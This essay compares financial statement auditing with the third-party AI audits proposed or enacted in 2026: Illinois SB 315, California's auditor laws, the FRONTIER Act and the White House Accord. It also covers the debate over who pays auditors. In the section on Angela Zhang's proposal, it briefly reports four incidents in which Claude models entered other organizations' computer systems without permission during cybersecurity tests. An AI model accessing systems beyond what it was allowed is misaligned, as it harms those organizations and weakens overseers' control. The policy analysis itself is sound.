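# Financial statement auditing as a precedent for paid third-party audits of AI developers

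## Financial audits and the audits required of AI developers

In a financial statement audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's accounts and gives a published opinion on whether they are materially correct. In the United States, publicly traded companies must have an audit every year and pay the auditor themselves. Investors and lenders rely on the auditor's opinion, so this client-pays arrangement creates a conflict of interest. Congress rewrote the rules around it in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

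During 2026, lawmakers and AI companies began to copy the arrangement used for financial audits. In an AI audit, an outside party examines whether a developer's safety claims are true, its controls work, or it complies with the law. Illinois enacted a law requiring the largest developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028, and a bill before Congress would extend that requirement nationwide. California enacted two laws on who may perform AI audits. In September, six technology companies signed a pledge at the White House that includes outside audits. How useful financial auditing is as a precedent depends first on how similar the two kinds of audit are.

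### What a financial auditor does

A company's managers, not its auditor, prepare its financial statements (the balance sheet, income statement, statement of cash flows and explanatory notes). They follow published rules, which in the United States are called generally accepted accounting principles. Every line in the statements is a set of claims by management. If the balance sheet shows $40 million of inventory, management is claiming that the goods exist, that the company owns them and that they are worth that much. The auditor collects evidence for and against such claims.

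Auditors test a sample of transactions, because checking every one would mean redoing the company's bookkeeping. They first work out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong, such as in a new line of business or an estimate that leaves managers a lot of discretion, and concentrate their testing there. For sales, they might select some invoices and look for the matching order, shipping record and payment. They also write directly to customers to ask what they owe, and attend the stock count. If they find more errors in a sample than they expected, they test more.

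How much error auditors can accept depends on materiality. A misstatement is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Auditors usually judge this by size. An error of $10,000 would not matter to an investor in a company that earns $2 billion a year. But a small misstatement can still be material, for example if it conceals a bribe. The auditor sets a threshold in dollars before testing begins and uses it to plan the samples.

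The opinion is the auditor's signed conclusion. It gives "reasonable assurance", meaning a high level of confidence but not certainty, that the accounts contain no material misstatement. Accountants also review quarterly figures, a less extensive job that gives only limited assurance. In a review, the accountant reports having found nothing that would require a material change. Most audit opinions are unqualified, or "clean". An auditor who finds a material but confined problem issues a qualified opinion, and one who finds the accounts misleading as a whole issues an adverse opinion. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence disclaims an opinion.

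Readers often overestimate what a clean opinion covers. The auditor does not guarantee that every figure is exact, that the company is well run or a good investment, or that there was no fraud. Auditors look for material misstatements caused by fraud as well as by honest error, but managers who forge documents and collude with outsiders can deceive a competent auditor. The opinion concerns a period that has already ended, except that US auditors must consider whether there is substantial doubt that the company will survive the coming year.

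### The US system since 2002

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002, kept the arrangement in which companies pay their own auditors but added safeguards. An audit committee of directors independent of management now hires the auditor, sets the fee and oversees the work, so the executives who prepared the figures no longer choose who checks them. The Act also tightened the rules on auditor independence, which means freedom, in fact and in appearance, from interests that would sway an auditor's judgement. For example, an audit firm may not sell many kinds of consulting and other non-audit services to a company it audits.

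Congress also extended the audit to internal controls, which are a company's own procedures for preventing and catching errors or breaches, such as a rule that the clerk who registers a new supplier cannot also approve payments to it. Under Section 404 of the Act, management must assess its controls over financial reporting every year, and under Section 404(b) the outside auditor must give a separate opinion on them. Smaller companies are exempt from 404(b). If a flaw in the controls leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or caught, it counts as a material weakness, and the company must disclose it. The AI audits of 2026 resemble the opinion on controls more closely than the opinion on the accounts.

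The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) registers, inspects and disciplines the firms that audit US public companies, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator. The National Law Review's *Notes from an evening with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, by two corporate advisers who hosted a PCAOB member, calls it the auditor of the auditors. The advisers were surprised that the PCAOB has authority over audit firms but not over the companies those firms audit, so a company's board of directors may never learn of a finding about its own audit unless it asks.

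### Illinois: a duty to hire an auditor

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first state law that requires AI developers to hire an independent auditor. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026.

The Illinois Act requires a "large frontier developer" to retain an auditor. To qualify, a company must have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. The company and its affiliates must also have had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, point out that California and New York use the same revenue threshold in their frontier AI laws, neither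 of which requires an audit. The Illinois Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the requirement to retain an auditor every year begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

The auditor examines compliance with one section of the Act. That section requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which documents its own protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.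 The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer treats a capability as dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and the risks of using models inside the company. The section also requires developers to publish a report with each new model and to avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

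The developer must comply with its own framework, and the auditor must check whether it did. But the developer chooses the thresholds and the mitigations, and the Act sets no minimum for either, so a developer that follows a weak framework could get a good report. In financial auditing, by contrast, the company applies rules that somebody else wrote.

The auditor's report must describe whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The report must cover the audit's methods, the personnel and their conflicts of interest, and include the lead auditor's signature. Some of this language comes from accounting, but the Act omits the definitions that accounting provides. It does not define "material" or name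 a level of assurance. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase whose meaning for AI safety is unsettled. The audit provision does not require the auditor to run evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, though an auditor could use them as evidence.

The Act keeps the client-pays model of financial auditing. The developer hires the auditor and may pay it, provided that neither has a financial interest in the other and that the fee does not depend on the result. The Act contains no equivalent of the audit committee, so executives can choose the auditor themselves. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer may require the auditor to review them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

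Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the state attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The developer makes the redactions, on grounds that include trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full text. The drafters seem to have expected that officials would sometimes have it, because the Act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests. But the Act gives officials no clear way to check whether a developer has redacted an important finding.

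Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a draft from May, a developer that fails to commission the audit or breaks its own framework would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general could sue. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales. The penalty section applies only to developers and sets no fine for an auditor who signs a careless or false report.

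### California: rules for auditors without a duty to hire one

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate the people who sell audits but do not require any developer to have one.

According to a legal summary on Mondaq, AB 1405 prohibits anyone in California from offering, selling or conducting a covered AI audit from January 1, 2029 unless they have registered with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems an AI company needs in order to comply with state law. Registered auditors must meet independence rules, including a ban on evaluating their own earlier work, and must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Each report must state its limitations and the remedies for any deficiency found. The agency can investigate alleged violations, remove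 an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants in good standing are treated as meeting some of the independence and reporting requirements, which in principle makes it easier for them to enter the new market.

SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above the register. An auditor that can show expertise in assessing AI risks may apply for designation as an independent verification organization (IVO), and must then report each year on its methods, its governance and any funding that bears on its independence. The incentive for a developer to hire an IVO is legal. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that the developer had an audit under the statute is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An early version of the bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered a much stronger incentive, a rebuttable presumption that a developer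 with a certified model had taken reasonable care. It is unclear how much weight judges will give the milder wording.

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed them up. SB 813 had given the agency until January 1, 2028 to set up the IVO system; under the order the agency must publish application requirements and designation criteria by May 1, 2027. For the opening of the auditor register, Mondaq's summary gives both May 1 and December 1, 2027. The order also told the agency to work with national experts and send the governor recommendations by November 16, 2026, on four matters:

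- placing IVO staff on site at frontier AI companies
- having IVOs check the safety frameworks, model reports and risk assessments that those companies produce
- a "kill switch" that could shut down a frontier model, with the government confirming that it works
- wider incident reporting, to cover loss of control over a model

The Mondaq summary was written before that deadline and lists the questions but not the answers. The second item on the list would bring California closest to Illinois if the legislature made it compulsory, because California already has a law, in force since January 2026, under which large developers publish frameworks that an auditor could check. Virginia has gone only as far as a study. DLA Piper notes that the state's SB 384 directs officials to examine whether an IVO system would be feasible.

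### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a U.S. House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It has two tiers of audit, with thresholds based on spending as well as revenue over the preceding 36 months.

| Tier | Gross revenue | AI development spending | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | above $50 million | at least $1 billion | annual compliance audit |
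| Very large frontier developer | above $5 billion | at least $10 billion | the same, plus ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO |

For the lower tier, the sponsors copied the Illinois provision almost word for word, including the rules on payment, but extended the auditor's access from materials to personnel and systems. An auditor who can only read documents has to rely on the developer's account of much of what happens in training and deployment.

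The upper tier goes well beyond state law. An IVO would judge whether a developer's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would have to weigh, for example, a model's value to medicine against a small probability of a mass-casualty attack, and attest to its conclusion. Financial auditors report only on whether a company has described its position fairly, and leave investors to decide whether the risks are worth taking.

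The IVO would report at least every six months, simultaneously to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, so the developer could not negotiate the text before the government saw it. Under the Illinois law, the report goes to the developer first. Federal officials could read the unredacted version on request. If the IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. A developer that broke these rules would risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately, so refusing to hire an IVO for a year could cost about $365 million.

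The developer would still pick its IVO, but only from organizations that the Under Secretary had licensed. The Under Secretary would write the rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding, and could revoke a licence, for instance if an IVO had not flagged inadequate safeguards in models it had verified. The bill would shield a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless an injured person or a victim's representative could prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Investors can sue financial auditors much more easily. The sponsors evidently also expected there to be few IVOs, since the bill would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, report every year on how many there are and how independent they have remained.

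If Congress passed the bill, the Illinois audit duty would probably lapse. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 315 among the state statutes that the bill's preemption clause targets. Passage does not look close. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Baker McKenzie lawyer Jonathan Tam wrote in a summary that circulated in late November that the congressional audit proposals had not yet become law. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits, the first time it has backed such audits at the federal level, but has not endorsed the whole bill.

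### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An analysis in the National Law Review describes its four layers. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. A separate internal team checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems the team finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the reports from both and makes sure the company acts on them.

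The Accord's design resembles that of a listed company, with management controls, internal audit, external audit and an audit committee. The signatories copied the parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley system that operate within a company but left out the oversight of auditors. The Accord sets no qualifications or independence standards for the external auditor, prescribes no methods and does not call for results to be published. It lets the company choose its auditor and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and a company that ignored it would face no penalty. The text allows that lawmakers might later turn its steps into law.

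### How the parts match

The table covers measures already adopted, and mentions the FRONTIER Act only where it would fill a gap.

| Financial auditing | AI counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Managers prepare accounts under common accounting rules | Developers write and publish their own safety frameworks | Common minimum standards for a framework; the FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary set them |
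| Opinion giving reasonable assurance | Illinois report on "substantial" compliance, from 2028 | A stated level of assurance and a definition of "material" |
| Client-pays | The same, in Illinois | Nothing |
| Audit committee hires the auditor | Accord's board committee oversees audit reports | Any legal duty to have such a committee, or power for it to hire |
| Section 404(b) opinion on controls | "Detailed assessment" of controls in the Illinois report | A formal opinion that the controls are effective or not |
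| Registration of audit firms | California register, compulsory from 2029 | Any register or licence for auditors in Illinois; the FRONTIER Act would license IVOs |
| PCAOB inspection and discipline | California's power to investigate auditors and strike them off | Routine inspection of completed audits |

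## Four views on who should audit AI developers and who should pay

Illinois took the client-pays arrangement from financial auditing almost unchanged. Some people who want AI audits think that was a mistake, and others doubt that compulsory audits will achieve much, whoever pays. The four main views in this debate overlap, because a person can want a regulator for AI auditors and still object to auditors taking money from the companies they check.

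### Developers buy audits and a public body oversees the auditors

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues for rules modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to cover the controls that keep AI systems safe. She makes this argument in *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*, a November 2026 commentary in The Korea Times.

Zhang's example is Anthropic, which plans to sell shares to the public. Its Claude AI models now write more than 90% of the contributions to its code and increasingly help design experiments and run safety audits. Investors would be buying shares in a company whose managers struggle to supervise much of its work. Zhang cites four incidents in which Claude models got into other organizations' computer systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. Investigators traced them to miscommunication between Anthropic and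 its testing partner, and to poorly secured test environments. Zhang concludes that AI safety depends on management as well as technology, and preventing management failures is a large part of what securities regulators do.

Her proposal follows the outline of Section 404. Companies would oversee critical safety controls continuously, independent auditors would assess them regularly, and regulators would scrutinize any material weakness. Zhang also argues that voters have not united behind AI safety rules partly because safety failures have no direct financial consequences for them. Once their pension funds own shares in AI companies, a catastrophe or a costly lawsuit could reduce their savings, and they would have a reason to demand better controls.

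Zhang does not discuss who should pay the auditor. Under Section 404(b) the client pays, so a law modeled on it would work the same way unless Congress chose otherwise. Her proposal would protect the public only where the public's interests match those of shareholders. A developer that never listed its shares would not be covered, and a disaster whose victims could not win compensation might not lower the share price much.

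Miles Brundage argues more broadly for audits that serve the public as well as investors. He spent seven years at OpenAI and now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI auditing but does not sell audits. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, quotes him as saying that AI companies "kind of write their own rules" about outside testing. Brundage does not expect audits to depend on legislation alone. Large customers might insist on audits before they buy, and insurers before they write a policy.

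Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier AI Auditing* what a full auditing system might look like, though not all 48 authors endorse every claim. They want outside parties with deep access to confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They argue that it would not be enough for developers to publish more, because companies have good reasons to keep many details secret and outsiders need expertise to interpret them. Financial auditors deal with the same problem by reading a company's private records and publishing only their conclusions.

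The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would go well beyond the Illinois law, which deals with catastrophic risk. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models used only internally, and could read governance records and interview staff. They would use a scale of four AI Assurance Levels to state how much confidence readers should place in each report. A report's conclusions would lapse once the model or its safeguards had changed enough to undermine them. Financial auditors have an easier task in this respect because they audit a year that has already ended.

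The paper also proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. It would write baseline standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from those who fell short. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. The government would give final approval to the standards, but the body would not be a government department, so it could offer the salaries needed to recruit specialists. To keep the AI industry or the auditors from capturing it, its board would include many members from outside both, and several governments could share the power to appoint and remove them.

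Brundage and colleagues support public oversight of auditors but disagree with Sarbanes-Oxley on payment. They would forbid fees that depend on the result, as Illinois does, but they do not think this is enough, because an auditor may still expect to lose future work or access if its report is harsh. They would prefer to move away from having developers pay their auditors before the market grows much larger, and they called for progress by the end of 2026. They recommend no particular alternative and admit that there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

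### Licensed verifiers compete and developers gain legal protection

A government agency may be too slow, and have too few specialists, to write detailed safety rules for AI. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that the government instead set required outcomes, such as a ceiling on a particular risk, and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete for clients by finding cheaper or less intrusive ways to reach the required outcomes, which would give them a reason to invest in better methods.

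Competition could also reward leniency, since many developers would prefer an undemanding regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the licence to prevent this. The government would monitor each regulator's results, and a regulator that let its clients exceed the permitted risk could lose its licence and therefore its business. This works only if officials can measure those results, which is much harder for a catastrophe that has never happened than for events such as factory accidents, which are frequent enough to count.

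Like financial statement auditing, California's SB 813 relies on licensed private verifiers, but it doesn't require AI developers to hire one. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, told United Nations officials in September that AI companies would face evaluation "by folks that understand the process, that understand the technology". He also wants governments and AI companies to set up committees to write standards for the evaluators.

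Developers that hire an IVO under SB 813 can use the audit as evidence if someone sues them. In theory, this gives them a reason to choose a demanding IVO, because an audit by a lax one is unlikely to persuade a judge. A credible audit is more valuable to developers that are more afraid of lawsuits. The presumption in the early version of the bill would also have made a bad audit more harmful, since an injured person would have had to overcome that presumption in court.

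Securities law contains a limited precedent for using an audit as a defence against liability. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over false statements in the documents a company files when it sells securities to the public. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they reasonably relied on accounts that an auditor had certified, but the issuing company cannot. Under SB 813, the audit can also help the developer itself.

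Some supporters of audits criticise this reward. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving developers "something for nothing", meaning broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits by unqualified people. They think the case for protection is strongest where a user has knowingly misused a model and the developer could not plausibly have prevented it even by following best practice. They are more sympathetic to protecting auditors, because a small audit firm that could face claims far larger than its fee might refuse to examine the riskiest systems. But they would limit this protection too, so that victims still have someone to sue.

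### Someone other than the developer pays

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California assemblymember behind both of the state's auditor laws, worries about what evaluators leave out of their reports. Some evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Banning fees that depend on the result would not remove this fear of losing access.

People who hold this view usually cite credit ratings as their precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold bonds paid agencies to rate those bonds, and could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistake. She wants companies and governments to pool money to pay evaluators.

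Anthropic also prefers pooled funding, although it would be one of the companies under audit. In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the government fund evaluators itself or arrange pooled funding, possibly through a common industry fund. Officials could also rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, and assign the highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. Even with pooled funding, a developer that can choose its evaluator has some power over it, and random assignment would address this problem.

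Anthropic would eventually like a government agency to be able to do the evaluations, perhaps replacing private evaluators altogether. It also rejects the legal reward that SB 813 offers. It believes compliance with a federal regime should not by itself give a developer immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption against liability under state law.

Anthropic maintains that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", but it is paying Accenture directly for the embedded evaluators it announced in September, citing the urgency of the work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. There is no ready-made fund for it to use, and Anthropic notes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation.

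Anthropic's lobbying is harder to reconcile with the framework. The company has shown members of Congress a draft bill that would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic propone una legge sulla sicurezza dell'AI* reports that the draft would let developers pay these evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the findings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, which also allows developers to pay. Anthropic may have judged that Congress was more likely to accept this arrangement, but the draft is weaker on this point than the framework.

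More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have called in a public letter for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent", according to The Straits Times. At a minimum, they say, a frontier AI company should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on what the evaluator finds. They are asking for less than pooled funding, since a developer could meet all these conditions and still pay its evaluator.

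Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) ask in *Public vs Private Bodies* which audits private firms should do. They compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, including those for aircraft, medical software and the accounts of public companies. Government bodies did more of the work where the information was sensitive, checking compliance was expensive, the risks were uncertain, and a failure could badly hurt outsiders. In aviation, officials help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials judge only the auditors.

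The most advanced AI models meet all four conditions. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to take part directly in safety-critical model tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could audit a company's governance and security, and run tests that need only a model's inputs and outputs, under public supervision. By this logic, private auditors are a reasonable choice for the Illinois audit, which is mostly about governance. The FRONTIER Act would give private organizations the much more delicate job of deciding whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

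Stein and colleagues propose a system funded by public budgets and industry fees. They estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States might need hundreds of public employees for the work. Their comparison of nine regimes shows how governments usually divide the work between officials and private auditors, but they did not measure how well any of the regimes performs. They assume that matching the auditor to the type of risk makes the audit effective.

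Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a variant in which the industry pays collectively. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes his July 14, 2026 call for a Frontier AI Standards Body. He would base it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and which oversees them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI companies would submit each new model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the process had proved effective, no company could release a model in the United States without going through it. On July 17, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, but the Accord that companies signed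 in September created no such body.

Nguyen and colleagues think industry funding would bring back the conflict of interest that discredited credit ratings. The comparison is only partly fair, because a company that disliked its bond rating could go to another agency, whereas a developer would have no rival standards body. Developers might still influence the body together, since they would provide all of its money. FINRA tries to limit this by having public members outnumber industry members on its board, though the public members' interests can change. Nguyen and colleagues would go further by using only money from outside the industry to write the standards, while AI companies would fund shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations. Any company that funded the system would also have to commit to several years of access to its models,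 so that it could not quietly withdraw its funding or the access.

### Mandatory audits would be premature, costly or empty

Opponents of compulsory audits and safety tests give several reasons. The Trump administration claims that mandatory safety testing would cause the United States to lose the AI "race" with China, according to Zhang, who disagrees. Industry groups add that economic progress and national security both depend on developing AI without restrictions. If these opponents are right, even a good audit could do harm, because a Chinese rival that didn't have to be audited would keep working in the meantime. The White House Accord avoids this objection because companies don't have to follow it.

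Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, puts the responsibility on the company that makes the product. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* quotes him as saying that a company with doubts about a product's safety should not release it. He was responding to calls for a slowdown in AI development, not to an audit bill, and Nvidia signed the Accord, so he evidently does not object to outside auditors as such. But his principle relies on the developer's own judgement of its product, which an audit is supposed to check.

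Some supporters of audits also worry about the cost. Brundage and colleagues accept that a mandate could burden companies without making anyone much safer, and that a startup unable to afford even a basic audit might give up on a product. The revenue thresholds in the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act would exempt most startups, so this objection applies more to a future extension of those laws than to the laws as written.

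A more basic objection is that nobody yet knows how to measure what an AI audit is meant to certify. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure test results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are less accurate for systems of several interacting agents than for a single model. "It's a mess," she said. Neither researcher is campaigning against audits, and Reuel co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, but a lawmaker could reasonably see their doubts as a reason to wait.

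OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI rules includes third-party audits. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the blueprint is written as a list of duties when it "is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". If a law required the audits before the prerequisites existed, companies could comply on paper without anyone learning much. Nguyen and colleagues agree that the science is unsettled but do not want to wait. They would start by certifying a company's processes and monitoring, and would say openly that early evaluations carry only provisional confidence.

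Auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government in the 1980s and 1990s. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued that auditors often checked an organization's systems of control instead of the work itself. Organizations responded by producing the procedures and records that auditors could check. The audits reassured outsiders but did not necessarily show whether a hospital treated its patients well.

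Financial auditing was one of Power's main examples. Careful and careless auditors would word a clean opinion the same way, so a reader cannot tell from the opinion which kind wrote it. When a company collapses soon after a clean opinion, people tend to blame that auditor and call for more auditing, and they seldom ask whether an audit could have found the problem.

Power's argument applies closely to the Illinois law, because the auditor checks a developer against its own framework. The developer could fill the framework with steps that are easy to document and complete them all, while its model remained dangerous in ways the framework did not mention. Power's argument does not show that this will happen, but it means that a run of good reports would be weak evidence that the models were safe.

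Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, sees a similar danger in compulsory assessments. He and his colleagues concluded that organizations assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum. He told Jefferson Public Radio that this can make it harder for assessors to win the cooperation they need for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan shares his concern about tests done for show but concludes that strong legal requirements would prevent them.

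### Where the views part

The four views make different predictions about how auditors and their clients behave. The history of financial auditing bears on six points of disagreement:

- **Payment:** whether auditors go easier on a company that hires and pays them, even when the fee does not depend on the result, and whether they do better work when somebody else chooses or pays them.
- **Reputation and liability:** whether fear of a ruined name or a lawsuit keeps an auditor honest. Legal protection for auditors would weaken the second of these.
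- **Cost:** how much a compulsory audit adds to a company's expenses, and whether the burden falls mainly on smaller companies.
- **Oversight:** whether inspecting auditors makes their audits better. Almost everyone who wants AI audits assumes that some public body will be able to tell good ones from bad.
- **Concentration:** whether enough capable firms will enter the market. Neither competition among verifiers nor random assignment can do much if there are only two or three to choose from, and a regulator may hesitate to take a licence from one of them.
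- **Standards:** whether an auditor can reach a meaningful conclusion while experts still disagree about what a safe model is and how to test for one.

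## Whether an auditor can judge the company that pays it

An audit protects outsiders only if the auditor finds what is wrong and reports it. In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in a client's accounting system and report it. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, lists this as one of the two most cited definitions. If an auditor finds 80% of serious breaches and reports half of those, outsiders learn of only 40% of all serious breaches.

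Skill, access and time mostly determine whether an auditor finds a breach. The main risk of having the company pay is that the auditor won't report a breach it finds, because the company can replace an auditor whose opinion it dislikes.

### What an auditor stands to lose

Suppose an auditor has found a breach and cares only about money. If it reports the breach, the client may dismiss it, and it will lose the profits it expected from that client in later years. If it stays silent and the truth comes out, it may lose other clients or have to pay damages to investors. It will therefore report the breach if:

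*chance of exposure × loss from exposure > added chance of dismissal × future profit from the client*

Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, explain where DeAngelo thought an auditor's future profit came from. An auditor has to learn a new client's business, so the first audit costs more than later ones. Firms competing for the work bid below the cost of the first audit and recover the loss in later years, when a rival would still have to learn the business. An auditor dismissed early therefore loses money it has not yet recovered. But an auditor that conceals a breach to keep one client risks its profits from all the others. DeAngelo treated those profits as a kind of collateral for the auditor's honesty.

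An auditor's incentive to report a client's breach depends heavily on the client's size relative to the audit firm. Suppose a firm's future profits from all its clients are worth $100 million, and each client's share of profit equals its share of revenue. Reporting a breach makes the client 50 percentage points more likely to dismiss the firm. If the firm stays silent, there is a 10% chance that its silence is exposed, which would cost it 20% of the profits from its other clients.

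| | Client provides 0.5% of revenue | Client provides 30% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Future profit from the client | $0.5 million | $30 million |
| Expected loss from reporting | $0.25 million | $15 million |
| Loss if silence is exposed | $19.9 million | $14 million |
| Expected loss from silence | $1.99 million | $1.4 million |
| Cheaper choice | Report | Stay silent |

On these invented figures, the firm would report a client that provided less than about 4% of its revenue. For the client that provides 30%, staying silent would be cheaper than reporting even if exposure were certain. Fines could not easily change that, because at a 10% chance of exposure, getting caught would have to cost more than $150 million before reporting became cheaper, and the whole firm is worth only $100 million.

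DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones, because they have more to lose and depend less on any one client. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that auditors become much more efficient as they get to know a client, and that DeAngelo was vague about why a firm with more to lose should be better at discovering breaches. Her argument is more convincing about honesty than about competence, because a large firm could have a strong incentive to report a breach and still send staff who do not know enough to recognise one.

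### Why companies bought audits before the law required them

Many American companies hired auditors before Congress required public companies to have audits in the 1930s. They did so because investors who cannot check a company's accounts pay less for its shares.

Suppose a sound company is worth $100 million and a troubled one $60 million. If investors cannot tell them apart and think both equally likely, they will offer $80 million for either. The owner of the sound company would gain $20 million by proving that its accounts are honest, so a $1 million audit is worth buying. But the audit raises the price only if investors trust the auditor, so the owner would waste the fee on one known to approve everyone. Once most sound companies have audits, investors start to suspect companies without them.

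A similar problem arises after the sale, because managers can spend shareholders' money on themselves. Investors expect some of this, so they pay less for the shares, and managers can therefore gain by accepting a check on their conduct. Economists call the losses from such conduct agency costs. *Weak Incentives for Audit Quality*, a study of the auditors of brokerage firms, treats them as the main reason that companies want good audits.

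Simunic and Stein argue that outsiders rely on the auditor's name because they cannot watch the audit being done. This would explain why companies often replace a local accountant with a well-known national firm when they first sell shares to the public. There is also some evidence that companies value quality when they choose an auditor. In a thesis essay with Angela Pettinicchio, Mert Erinc found that companies tend to prefer firms that perform better in PCAOB inspections.

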